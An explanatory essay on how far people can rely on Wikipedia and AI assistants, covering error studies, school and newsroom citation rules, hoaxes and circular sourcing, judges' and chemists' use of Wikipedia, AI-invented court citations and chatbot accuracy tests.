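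*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents a program called CLAIRE that looks for such contradictions across the whole English edition. It starts from a short statement, such as "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936", taken from the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer. A language model searches Wikipedia for related passages, reads them, and decides what to search for next. Here it finds Costa's own article, which gives his birth date as February 1902, so he was 34. The program then scores how likely a contradiction is, and a person looks at the evidence and decides whether the contradiction is real.

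The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from a November 2024 copy of Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Across English Wikipedia, this would mean that between 38 million and 122 million facts contradict another fact in it.

The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because the program misses some contradictions. On a test set with many doubtful cases, it sorted only 69% of facts correctly. It also can't detect an error that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. If every article repeated the Salomon myth, CLAIRE would not flag it. It would also miss a hoax about someone no other article mentions.

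The 3.3% figure, though, is a minimum for contradictions, not for false statements. When two dates conflict, the one in the sample may be correct. If each conflict involved one true statement and one false one, about 1.7% of facts would be false on this evidence alone. Some conflicts come from different definitions rather than mistakes. The data don't prove that the real error rate is above 3.3%, but it probably is, because the method can't detect many kinds of error.

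Many of the contradictions are minor. The team built a separate collection of 331 from articles on important topics. Of these, 55% concerned numbers, and in nearly half of those the figures differed by just one, often in a year. CLAIRE flagged statements about history most often (17.7%) and about mathematics least often (5.6%). The percentages for each subject include false alarms, and nearly all are well above the 6.3% it flagged in the full sample, so they are more useful for ranking subjects than for estimating how often each is wrong.

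### What an average hides

Bruckman, a scholar of online communities, thinks a heavily read Wikipedia article may be the most accurate form of information people have ever created, while a short one can be "total garbage", so an average over both kinds describes neither. Hammwöhner and colleagues saw this uneven quality as the main reason favourable studies and embarrassing news stories kept appearing side by side, since researchers measured typical quality and journalists rightly reported the worst cases. A traditional encyclopedia has to ensure that even its worst article meets a certain standard, and a good average doesn't show that Wikipedia does the same.

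Comparisons with other encyclopedias also leave out most of the neglected articles, because they can only use topics that both works cover. The German team had to draw 205 Wikipedia articles at random to find 50 with a counterpart in Brockhaus.

A random sample of all articles has the opposite problem, because it includes many that hardly anyone reads. Suppose 5% of articles receive 90% of the visits and get 1% of their facts wrong, while the rest get 5% wrong. If all articles contain the same number of facts, a random sample would show an error rate of about 4.8%, but the average visit would be to an article with an error rate of 1.4%.

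Popularity is an imperfect guide to accuracy, however. Rosenzweig found several errors in only one biography, the 10,000-word article on Franklin Roosevelt, which had gone through nearly a thousand edits. Two of the errors were significant, including the wrong year for the Supreme Court decision that struck down one of Roosevelt's main economic laws. A subject's importance to scholars also doesn't show how much work editors have put into it. In 2006 Wikipedia had 3,100 words on the history of American postage stamps and one sentence on the cultural history of the United States.

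Each of these figures describes Wikipedia on a particular date. *Social Media*, a review of online tools in medicine, notes that the drug articles in Clauson's test had improved in just 90 days. Nature's figure of 3.9 faults per article comes from 42 pages as they stood in autumn 2005, when the English edition was adding about 1,500 articles a day. Wikipedia editors labelled the articles in which Nature had found errors, and both encyclopedias corrected some of their entries within months.

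## How did schools and universities move from bans to guided use?

After the fall semester of 2006, Neil Waters was marking final exams in Japanese history at Middlebury College in Vermont when he noticed that about six students had made the same mistake in almost the same words. They wrote that the Jesuits had supported the Shimabara Rebellion, an uprising of 1637 and 1638, but the few Jesuits left in Japan were in hiding and in no position to help rebels. The students had learned the claim from Wikipedia while cramming, according to *Wikipedia Citations Banned at Middlebury*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Tech. Nature's favourable count of errors, published a year earlier, covered science articles and did not show whether Wikipedia was reliable on a question this obscure.

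### The Middlebury rule

Waters traced the mistake with Google in under a minute and wrote a policy in less than two. The history department passed it in January 2007 after about three minutes, as Waters (2007) recalled in *Wikiphobia*, an article for the student newspaper. It had two parts:

1. Students are responsible for the accuracy of what they write, and cannot escape the consequences of errors by pointing to Wikipedia "or any similar source that may appear in the future".
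2. Students may not cite Wikipedia, although it may lead them to a source they can cite.

The department also discussed banning students from using Wikipedia at all, as Jaschik (2007) reported in *A Stand Against Wikipedia*. Its chair, Don Wyatt, opposed this because many articles had good bibliographies and because students would ignore the ban. The policy set no fixed penalties. Wyatt doubted that anyone would reject a paper over a single Wikipedia footnote, but said that repeated ones would lower the grade and could even mean failing.

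Wikipedia's representatives agreed with the rule. A spokeswoman called it "a sensible policy", and Wales said he hoped students wouldn't cite Britannica either. Waters's department already refused citations to printed general encyclopedias. So the rule was only partly about accuracy. College students are meant to read the works an encyclopedia summarizes, even if the summary contains no mistakes.

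Many newspapers still gave the impression that Middlebury had banned Wikipedia. The New York Sun ran the headline "Middlebury College Bans Use of Wikipedia," though its article explained that students could consult the site but not cite it. Waters received both hate mail and fan mail.

The ban on citing Wikipedia would not have prevented the mistake that led to it, because the students had used Wikipedia to study for an exam and cited nothing. Only the first part of the policy, on responsibility, addressed that kind of mistake. A ban on citing can also make mistakes harder to trace, since it gives students who rely on Wikipedia a reason to leave it out of their footnotes.

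Alan Liu, an English professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had adopted a different rule in 2006. Jaschik reports that Liu told students not to use Wikipedia as their main or only reference for anything complex, controversial or central to their argument. His rule is closer to calibrated reliance, because students must check more where errors are more likely or matter more. It is also harder to enforce, because students have to judge which claims are central or controversial.

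By 2011 the Middlebury rule had become an informal habit. The department had wanted it printed on every syllabus, but a history major told The Middlebury Campus, for its article *Academic jury still out on Wikipedia*, that he had never seen it on one and that teachers seemed to take it for granted. Waters thought Wikipedia's history articles had improved, but he still often found mistakes in his own field. Jason Mittell, a colleague who taught film and media, replied that the books on his office wall surely contained errors too.

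### What students and professors did anyway

Some schools went further than Middlebury. In 2007 Linda O'Connor, a librarian at a New Jersey middle school, hung posters reading "Just Say No to Wikipedia" above every computer in her library. *Truce Be Told* (Hough, 2011) describes how O'Connor first softened the wording and later took the posters down. Students were getting Wikipedia's answers from other websites without realizing it, so she decided to teach them how to evaluate websites in general.

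College students had mostly worked out for themselves how to use Wikipedia. *How today's college students use Wikipedia for course-related research* (Head and Eisenberg, 2010) drew on focus groups and spring 2009 survey responses from 2,318 students at six American campuses. Campus Technology's *8 in 10 Students Turn to Wikipedia for Research* (2010) reports that 82% used Wikipedia for background on their coursework, and 52% did so frequently even when their instructors advised against it. Forty percent used it at the very beginning of a project, another 30% near the beginning, and only 2% toward the end.

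Students seldom used Wikipedia as their only source. According to the University of Washington's *UW study finds Wikipedia first stop for many student researchers* (2010), more students used course readings (97%), Google (95%) and scholarly databases (93%) than used Wikipedia. Starting with Wikipedia and finishing elsewhere is roughly what Wales recommended. These figures show when students opened Wikipedia, but not whether they later checked what they had read there. Most students neither cited Wikipedia nor told their professors they used it, so a professor who looked only at footnotes might have concluded that they were avoiding it.

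The sample may also make students' research habits look better than they were. *Lessons Learned* (Head and Eisenberg, 2009), an earlier report on the same survey, gives a response rate of 8%. Respondents had an average grade of B+, and students with careless habits may have been less likely to fill in a questionnaire about research.

Professors used Wikipedia too. Dooley (2010), in *Wikipedia and the Two-Faced Professoriate*, asked American academics how credible they found it and how often they used it in their teaching or research. Of the 105 who answered, only 20 said they never used it for their work. Just over half rated it between moderately and very credible, and none rated it extremely credible. Dooley relied on people passing the survey to others they knew, so the percentages may not hold for academics in general.

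*Wikipedia at university* (Aibar et al., 2015) reports 913 responses to a survey sent to every faculty member at two large public universities. Most respondents used Wikipedia regularly and thought well of its articles. Most also saw its value for teaching, but few used it that way. Embarrassment may have played a part. A staff member at Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps teachers use Wikipedia in their courses, told KQED that academics at conferences used to ask her not to let their department chair see them talking to her.

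A professor can have good reasons to use a source and still warn students about it, although Dooley's title suggests hypocrisy. A historian of Japan who reads that the Jesuits backed the rebels will probably notice the mistake without looking anything up. A student new to the subject has to check the claim separately and may not know to do so. It therefore makes sense for the professor to use Wikipedia more freely than the student does, at least within the professor's own field.

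Students needed advice on how to use Wikipedia. *Getting a "quick fix"*, a study that followed a class of first-year liberal arts students through their first semester, found them unsure how they could use sources like Wikipedia. It concluded that direct and balanced advice from instructors might work better than either banning such sources or saying nothing about them.

### Learning by writing articles

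Some professors had students write for Wikipedia. In December 2005 Henry Smith of Columbia University had a graduate seminar write articles on sources for Japanese history, including 13 on dictionaries and encyclopedias. Smith told the New York Times that most students liked the exercise and found encyclopedia articles harder to write than they expected. Many remained ambivalent about Wikipedia itself.

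Wiki Education now supports such assignments on a large scale. A student typically chooses a subject that Wikipedia covers badly, reads published work on it, and then writes or expands the article with a footnote for each claim. Other editors can question, rewrite or revert the new text. The student has to follow the verifiability rule and sees how much an article depends on who happened to work on it.

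By Wiki Education's count, the programme and its predecessor have reached 152,000 students since 2010. According to its *Reflections on Spring 2026* (2026), about 6,300 students in 344 courses added 4.75 million words and more than 50,000 references that spring, or about one reference for every 95 words.

The main study of what students learn from this dates from fall 2016. According to Wiki Education's *Fulfilling your potential* (2019), the researcher Zachary McDowell worked with the organization to survey 97 instructors and 1,627 of about 6,000 participating students, and held 13 focus groups. Wiki Education's *What students learn from contributing to Wikipedia* (2017) reports that students found the work more motivating and satisfying than traditional writing assignments, and that it helped them develop academic and professional skills.

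These results rest on what students and teachers said about the course. About three-quarters of the students did not take part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. The study is decent evidence that students like the assignment, but weaker evidence that they become better at spotting false claims. Showing that would require a comparison group and tests before and after the course.

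Some educators still discourage the use of Wikipedia. CUNY's *2026 Faculty Fellowships* includes a project at Hunter College in New York that trains special-education teachers and aims to turn Wikipedia "from a discouraged source into a tool for critical engagement".

### Leaving the page to judge it

Writing an article takes weeks, and someone who has just landed on an unfamiliar website may have only a minute or two. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, studied what skilled people do in that situation. They watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University judge live websites while thinking aloud. Participants could search the internet as they normally would. The researchers reported three tasks in detail:

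- **Bullying.** Participants compared articles from two medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred, and broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.
- **Minimum wage.** Participants judged a website whose owner describes itself as a nonprofit research organization. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels is behind it.
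- **Legal fees.** Nine schoolchildren had sued California over job protection for teachers, at a cost of more than a million dollars. Participants had five minutes to find out who paid. The answer was a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment of the smaller medical group (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judgment of the minimum-wage site (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
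| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Answer on the legal fees, scored for good sources (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to name the person who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Most historians and students read vertically, staying on the site and looking for signs of quality. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the references in the smaller group's article, and several took them as a reason to trust it. Four of its ten references were to a free online dictionary, two Yahoo news blogs and a legal advocacy group. Sixty percent of the students judged the smaller group's site more reliable than the Academy's.

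The fact-checkers read laterally, which means they glanced at the page, then opened new browser tabs to see what other sources wrote about the organization behind it. They left the smaller group's page after 32 seconds on average. They were slower to click on search results, and scanned the list for a source they recognized instead of opening the first link. This explains why they were the slowest to name the person who paid the legal fees. The students answered sooner but often relied on a partisan site.

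Ten years after the Middlebury vote, professional fact-checkers were using Wikipedia to check other websites. One spent eight seconds on the smaller group's page, then searched for the group's name and opened its Wikipedia article. The article described the 2002 split and linked to a newspaper story and to reports by civil rights organizations. Within two minutes he had an accurate picture of the group. Another fact-checker began the legal-fees task with Wikipedia and confirmed the answer in the Washington Post.

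The study was small, and two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did, so a larger sample might have shown smaller differences. The researchers also chose topics where it was easy to miss who was behind a website or a lawsuit, and gave high scores for finding out, a task well suited to lateral reading. Lateral reading may be less useful for finding a wrong date in an article whose author has no hidden interest.

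Students can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained high school teachers in one urban district to give six one-hour lessons over three months. Their students improved significantly more at judging online sources than students in comparison classes. In 2017, Wineburg had told Stanford News that many schools were still handing out checklists that suited "the web circa 2001" (*Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*).

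Lateral reading makes checks quicker, so more of them are worth making. An AI assistant's answer needs an extra step, though, because looking up the company that runs the assistant doesn't show whether a particular claim is true. *How to save Wikipedia from AI*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Star by researchers who teach source evaluation, recommends tracing the claim to its original source. The reader can then look into that source as the fact-checkers did. The researchers report that a few hours of teaching help people do this online, but warn that many users never open the links in AI answers.

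### Schools and ChatGPT

Many American schools banned ChatGPT from their devices, Inside Higher Ed reported in 2023. New York City's public schools, the country's largest school system, blocked it in January 2023, about five weeks after its release. The city's education department cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the answers. Students could still use ChatGPT on their phones, so the block had the same weakness that Wyatt had seen in a ban on using Wikipedia. The schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block in May 2023 and conceded that fear had led the city to overlook what the technology could offer.

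Later rules deal more with when and how students may use AI. A 2025 Ohio law gave public school districts until July 2026 to adopt an AI policy. Also in 2025, the University of Sydney began dividing its assessments into supervised and open ones. Students work without AI in supervised assessments, such as exams, unless the teacher permits it. They may use it in open assessments, such as essays written at home, because the university has no reliable way to stop them.

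In fall 2025, Wiki Education also issued new guidance on AI and began running students' edits through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, according to its *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (2026). The students publish their work on Wikipedia, so any fact an AI assistant invented could mislead many readers.

Geiger, who had edited Wikipedia since 2004 and taught at the University of California, San Diego, found that ChatGPT could pass his assignments with average essays. When he asked it for a course syllabus, though, the reading list included nonexistent works attributed to his favourite scholars. He first responded by writing assignments that ChatGPT would get wrong, but soon gave this up, partly because its developers might fix the flaws at any time.

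Geiger then made ChatGPT part of the coursework. His students had it write essays on questions from earlier years. They documented the process and handed in their prompts, an evaluation of the essay, any corrections and their reflections. Geiger reports insightful discussions about AI and the purpose of writing, but he did not test whether the students became better at judging other AI answers. They were also examining essays on a subject they were studying, which is easier than judging an answer about something unfamiliar.

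Geiger's own rule is never to trust an AI with work he cannot verify independently. He has asked ChatGPT for five ways to rephrase an awkward passage and picked the best, which fits this rule because he can judge a phrase at a glance.

### When the answer is right and the student learns nothing

The first part of the Middlebury policy applies to AI assistants too, since they are a "similar source" that appeared later. Students who repeat a chatbot's mistake are responsible for it. The second part works less well. A student who may consult Wikipedia but not cite it still has to find another source, read it and write the paper. An AI assistant can do all of that. A student could have an assistant write the entire essay, with footnotes to real books, and hand it in without breaking any rule against citing the assistant.

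Students could copy from Wikipedia too, but Waters found the page behind their answers almost immediately because it was public. An assistant writes new text for each request, so a teacher has no original to find. In 2023 Geiger thought it would be difficult or impossible to prove that a student had used ChatGPT. Wiki Education evidently finds detection software useful now, but an estimate that AI wrote a text is weaker evidence than a matching page.

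The rule for when to check accounts only for the loss from acting on a wrong answer. But a teacher who sets an essay on the Shimabara Rebellion wants students to learn by working out what happened, and a student who hands in an assistant's essay misses that learning even if every sentence is true. Calibrated reliance is therefore not enough for someone trying to acquire a skill, though it is enough for someone who needs a fact.

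*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment that measured this kind of loss among nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some of them practised mathematics with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Students with an ordinary chat version scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam where nobody could use it. Another group had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of answers. These students did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI. How much students lose therefore seems to depend on what the assistant does for them.

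More accurate models will make fewer mistakes like the one about the Jesuits. But they could make the learning problem worse, because a student who can hand in an assistant's first draft unchanged has even less reason to think about it. Sydney's supervised assessments at least show what students can do on their own. The Middlebury students also made their mistake in an exam, so Waters could see what they had learned.

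## How did journalists, judges and scientists come to rely on Wikipedia?

In September 2007, eight months after Middlebury's historians stopped students from citing Wikipedia, the Las Vegas Review-Journal cited it in a story about construction cranes. The reporter, Hubble Smith, had never used the site before and found its article while searching for background. A copy editor asked whether he realized that anyone could contribute to it. The newspaper checked the claim that ancient Greeks invented cranes and powered them with men and donkeys, then kept the reference. *Wikipedia in the Newsroom* (Shaw, 2008) collected such cases at a time when journalists were using Wikipedia more than their editors liked.

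### From curiosity to praise

In *From Anarchy to Wikiality, Glaring Bias to Good Cop*, Benjakob and Harrison divide press coverage of the English Wikipedia into four phases. Until about 2005, reporters treated it as a curiosity. MIT Technology Review predicted in 2001 that it would "probably never dethrone Britannica". From 2005, the year of the Seigenthaler affair, to 2008, reporters worried about its effect on truth. The comedian Stephen Colbert coined the word "wikiality" for a reality decided by majority vote, and urged viewers to save Africa's elephants by changing their population figures on Wikipedia.

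From 2011 to 2017, the main complaint about Wikipedia was bias. The New York Times ran a series on its shortage of women after a survey of contributors in which fewer than 13% of respondents were female. Since 2018, journalists have mostly praised Wikipedia as a check on misinformation. The Washington Post called it the internet's "good cop" that year, and many outlets later praised its coverage of COVID-19.

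Benjakob and Harrison both report on Wikipedia, for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz and for Slate respectively, and they want to see more journalism of this kind. They illustrate each phase with headlines they selected rather than a count of the coverage. VCU News (2011) describes a study in which Marcus Messner and a colleague examined 1,486 references to Wikipedia in five American newspapers over eight years, including the whole phase of alarm. Most references were neutral or positive, and the newspapers increasingly used Wikipedia as a source. The alarm may have been strongest in opinion pieces, while ordinary stories simply used the site.

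Benjakob and Harrison think Wikipedia improved, but they attribute much of the later praise to changes elsewhere. Its methods stayed the same while social media filled with false stories, so its requirement for published sources looked better by comparison.

### What editors allowed

Many newsrooms handled Wikipedia by habit rather than written rules. After the Seigenthaler affair, an editor at the New York Times told staff not to check facts with Wikipedia, according to The Signpost's *Newsroom use* (2008). The Philadelphia Inquirer cited Wikipedia in a 2007 article on the death of a television host, and its managing editor later reminded staff never to use it to verify or add to a story. Shaw found that the Washington Post had no written policy and that the Los Angeles Times allowed an occasional attribution. The Signpost's *In the news* (2008) reported that Agence France-Presse, the French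 news agency, had banned Wikipedia and Facebook as sources.

The news agency Reuters took a middle position in the handbook it put online in June 2009. The rule, which Loose Wire Blog's *Journalists Citing Wikipedia* (2011) quotes, was that Wikipedia "can be a good starting point for research", but journalists should not quote it, copy from it or link to it for background. They should move on to official websites or other sources worth citing, often listed at the bottom of the Wikipedia article. This is close to what Wales recommended and to how many students already worked. The examples suggest a shift from avoiding Wikipedia to starting there, but they come from a handful of newsrooms and don't show how common either rule was.

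Reporters disagreed about whether starting with Wikipedia saved time. Gilbert Gaul of the Washington Post told Shaw that it didn't, because he would have to check everything anyway. David Cay Johnston of the New York Times looked up thermodynamics and found a list of books by established researchers, which he considered a quick way to reach reliable sources. Both had a point. Footnotes make it quicker to check a claim, but they only help reporters who intend to check.

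A ban on citing Wikipedia had the same weakness in newsrooms as in colleges, since a reporter could copy a fact and name no source. The Financial Times dealt with this by making reporters responsible for their mistakes. In October 2008 its news editor warned staff that "I read it on Wikipedia" would be no excuse when someone demanded a correction, according to Jinfo's *Into the lions' den*.

### The Maurice Jarre hoax

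The French film composer Maurice Jarre died at the end of March 2009. Shane Fitzgerald, a 22-year-old student at University College Dublin, saw the news and added an invented quotation to Jarre's Wikipedia article. In the quotation, Jarre called his life one long soundtrack and said that when he died "there will be a final waltz playing in my head". Fitzgerald wanted to see whether journalists would use it.

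Wikipedia's editors deleted the unsourced quotation twice on March 30, the second time after six minutes. When Fitzgerald added it a third time, it stayed up for about 25 hours, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Wikiback Effect* (2009). The Guardian's obituary on March 31 opened and closed with his words. The Irish Times' *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries* reported that they also appeared in the Independent, on the website of BBC Music Magazine and in Indian and Australian newspapers. None of these publications discovered the hoax until Fitzgerald emailed them weeks later.

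Wikipedia's volunteers had treated the missing source as a reason to delete the quotation, while professional journalists printed it. Siobhain Butterworth, who handled readers' complaints at the Guardian, did not conclude that journalists should avoid Wikipedia. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes her advice not to use anything found there that they can't trace to a reliable primary source. The Guardian itself later slipped again. When its former editor Peter Preston died in 2018, it repeated a false claim from his Wikipedia article that one of his books had become a film with Samuel L. Jackson, according to Wikimedia UK's *How should journalists use Wikipedia?*

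Fitzgerald doubted that anyone would have noticed his hoax if he had kept quiet. Many of the known cases became known only when the hoaxer confessed, so we can't tell from them how often newspapers print false statements from Wikipedia.

### How a false claim acquires a source

Fitzgerald's quotation went from Wikipedia to the press. In circular sourcing, a false claim also makes the return journey:

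1. Someone adds a false statement to Wikipedia without a source.
2. A journalist copies it without saying where it came from.
3. A Wikipedia editor questions the statement, and another editor finds the newspaper article and cites it as proof.
4. Later writers see a statement with a respectable footnote and repeat it, which creates more articles to cite.

In February 2009, an anonymous prankster edited Wikipedia to add an extra first name to the already long name of an incoming German government minister, and scores of news outlets repeated it. By the prankster's account, when Wikipedia editors questioned the name, a press report served as the evidence for it.

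Wikipedia's verifiability rule offers little protection at that point, because it requires a reliable source to have published the claim, and by the third step one has. Even an official inquiry can become such a source. The Leveson report of 2012, on the standards of the British press, wrongly named a young Californian called Straub as a founder of the Independent. In October 2011 a friend had added Straub's name to the newspaper's Wikipedia article, where it stayed for a year (The Register, 2012).

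### Why copies add so little

People become more confident in a claim when they find it in two places. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the second source found it out separately. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that a source would report it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. One report then multiplies the odds by nine, making them 9 to 1.

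If a second source investigated independently, its report multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1. But sources that copy the first would repeat the claim whether it was true or false, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many of them there are.

| What the reader has | Odds that the claim is true | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Two independent sources | 81 to 1 | 1.2% |
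| One source and its copy | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Two sources, with an even chance that the second copied | about 16 to 1 | about 6% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because readers seldom know who copied whom. A copier always repeats the claim, while an independent source reports it 90% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. If the second source is equally likely to be either kind, its report appears 95% of the time when the claim is true and 55% when it is false, so the report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.7. A reader who mistakes a copy for independent confirmation will think an error is about one-eighth as likely as it is, and may skip a check worth making.

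The same applies to an AI assistant that has learned from Wikipedia. If it gives the same founding year for a town as Wikipedia, it may have got the year from Wikipedia during training, from a website that copied Wikipedia, or from a web search just before answering. A second company's assistant probably learned from much of the same text. Agreement between the two assistants is still some evidence, because they are unlikely to invent the same wrong year by chance. But it does little to rule out a mistake in the text both learned from. To check for that, the reader needs a source that got the year somewhere else, such as the town's own records.

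### Irish judges

American judges have cited Wikipedia openly since 2004, usually on matters of fact. A court in Utah, for example, consulted it on the term "jet ski". By October 2022, Wikipedia had appeared in 545 state and 1,834 federal cases. It is harder to tell whether judges also use it, without saying so, to learn the law.

Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (*Trial by Internet*, 2022) tested whether Wikipedia articles affect which decisions judges cite. They ran the test in Ireland, where only nine Supreme Court decisions had Wikipedia articles. Law students and lecturers wrote articles on 154 more. The researchers had paired these decisions by year and area of law, and by how often later judges had cited them. They posted one article from each pair, chosen at random, and held back the other. If judges then cited the 77 decisions with public articles more often than the other 77, the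 articles were the likely cause.

The first version of the study reported a 39% increase in citations, but the final version, *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024), reports 23%. An effect that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 even if the articles made no difference. The evidence is much stronger for the High Court, where most major cases begin and where judges cited the decisions with articles 66% more often. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court showed no measurable change. The High Court also had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. The researchers suspect that time pressure made Wikipedia more attractive, which fits the rule for when to check, since an extra ten minutes is harder to spare on a busy day.

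Judgments also became slightly more similar in wording to the public articles, even after the researchers excluded text quoted from the decisions. This suggests that some people used the students' summaries rather than just following a link to the decision. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the High Court citations.

The people using Wikipedia may have been judges, their assistants or the lawyers arguing the cases. Thompson and colleagues could not get the lawyers' filings, so they compared two kinds of citation. Citations that supported the judge's conclusion rose, while citations of decisions that the judge declined to follow barely changed. They argue that both should have risen if only lawyers were using Wikipedia, because each side would have found decisions to cite. But supporting citations were already about six times as common, so the same percentage increase in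 both would have added about six times as many supporting ones. The argument that judges used Wikipedia directly is therefore not strong.

The study measured the articles' influence on judges and did not test whether that influence led to errors. The decisions were genuine precedents, and the researchers had made sure that informed people wrote the articles, though the judges had no way of knowing that. The study also covers only a short period, because 66 of the 77 articles went online in May 2020 and the data end that December.

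### Chemists

In an earlier experiment, described in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley looked for the same kind of influence in science. They had doctoral students write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, such as the synthesis of the compound hydrastine. They posted a random half in January 2015, then compared the wording of all 43 with chemistry papers published in the six months before and in a six-month period starting three months after.

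Papers moved closer to the wording of the posted articles than to that of the unposted ones. Thompson and Hanley estimate that an article changed about one in every 830 meaningful words in related papers, or roughly five words in an average-length paper. The change appeared in introductions, results and conclusions but not in methods sections. Chemists may have used Wikipedia to describe their field rather than to plan experiments, although many would have planned their experiments before the articles existed.

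Five words is a small change, and nobody can point to a particular paper and say that Wikipedia influenced it. The researchers also ran a second round with 45 articles on econometrics, the statistics of economic data, but left the results out of the main analysis because so few people read the articles. The finding therefore rests on chemistry alone. Still, only about 0.01% of scientific papers cite Wikipedia, so anyone who judged its influence by citations would conclude that it had almost none.

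Neither experiment could show whether judges or chemists checked what they read, so neither measured reliance directly. But both showed that Wikipedia affected professional writing in ways readers could not have seen from the citations.

### AI in newsrooms and courts

News organizations have adopted rules on AI that resemble their later rules on Wikipedia. In 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. Semafor reported that in February 2025 the New York Times allowed staff to use approved AI tools to suggest headlines, edits and interview questions, but not to draft or substantially revise an article.

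As with Wikipedia, rules about using AI don't ensure that anyone checks its output. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer reading list on which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. A freelancer working for an outside company had used AI and had not looked up the titles. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and that the article attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a software developer. The site's policy already barred AI-generated material except in labelled demonstrations. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words. Jarre was dead and could not disown the quotation invented for him on Wikipedia. Newspapers learned it was fake because the person who invented it emailed them, which an AI tool will not do.

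The best-known failure of AI assistants in court is the invented case. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which courts found, or strongly implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed about 500 decisions in November 2025 and more than 1,000 by the spring of 2026. Many involved people without a lawyer. The total can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and part of the increase must come from opponents and judges looking harder. The database also omits inventions that nobody caught. An invented case is easy to expose by searching a legal database, but someone has to read the decision to discover that an assistant has misdescribed a real case.

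Courts have generally punished the failure to check rather than banned the tools. In a 2025 High Court case in London, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The court warned that lawyers who put false material before it could face contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

Judges' offices have made the same mistake. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, disclosed that members of their staff had used AI in preparing error-filled orders, which the judges had since withdrawn. Thompson and colleagues note that vLex, a commercial legal database, now uses language models to summarize judgments, so a judge who avoids chatbots and consults a professional source instead of Wikipedia may still be reading an AI-written summary.

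## Can accuracy tests tell us how far to rely on AI assistants?

The database of invented court cases shows that AI assistants sometimes make serious mistakes, but not how often. To measure that, someone has to choose questions, put them to the assistants and mark every answer, including the correct ones. Several organizations did this in 2025 and 2026, and their headline error rates range from 14% to 90%.

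### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in autumn 2026. Its staff had spent ten weeks asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. The report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand on whether they were accurate, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent over time, and balanced on civic matters.

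The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But some gave an old figure or policy as if it were current, and several described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one stopped answering coherently.

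Asking each chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 70 answers per question. That shows how consistent the answers to those questions are, but 22 questions are a tiny sample of what people ask. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, generated more than 22,000 questions and answers from the UK government's website and used them to test 11 models. It concluded that the models were competitive with one another but their high variance undermined trust.

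Repeating a question can reveal what kind of errors a chatbot makes. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong 10% of the time. The first always gets the same tenth of questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer each time. The second can answer every question, but gets each one wrong on a random tenth of days. They would score about the same on a test given on a single day. Asking the first chatbot again never exposes a mistake. Asking the second on two different days produces two wrong answers 1% of the time and one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time, when the difference would give the user a reason to check. Real assistants presumably make both kinds of error.

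### An average over different chatbots

The firm Dewey Square Group tested seven AI systems on voters' questions before the American midterm elections of November 2026, working for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good. About 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

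The systems' error rates differed widely. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four (Perplexity and three Google products) must have averaged about 7%. So the overall figure is less than half of Claude's error rate and about double that of some other systems.

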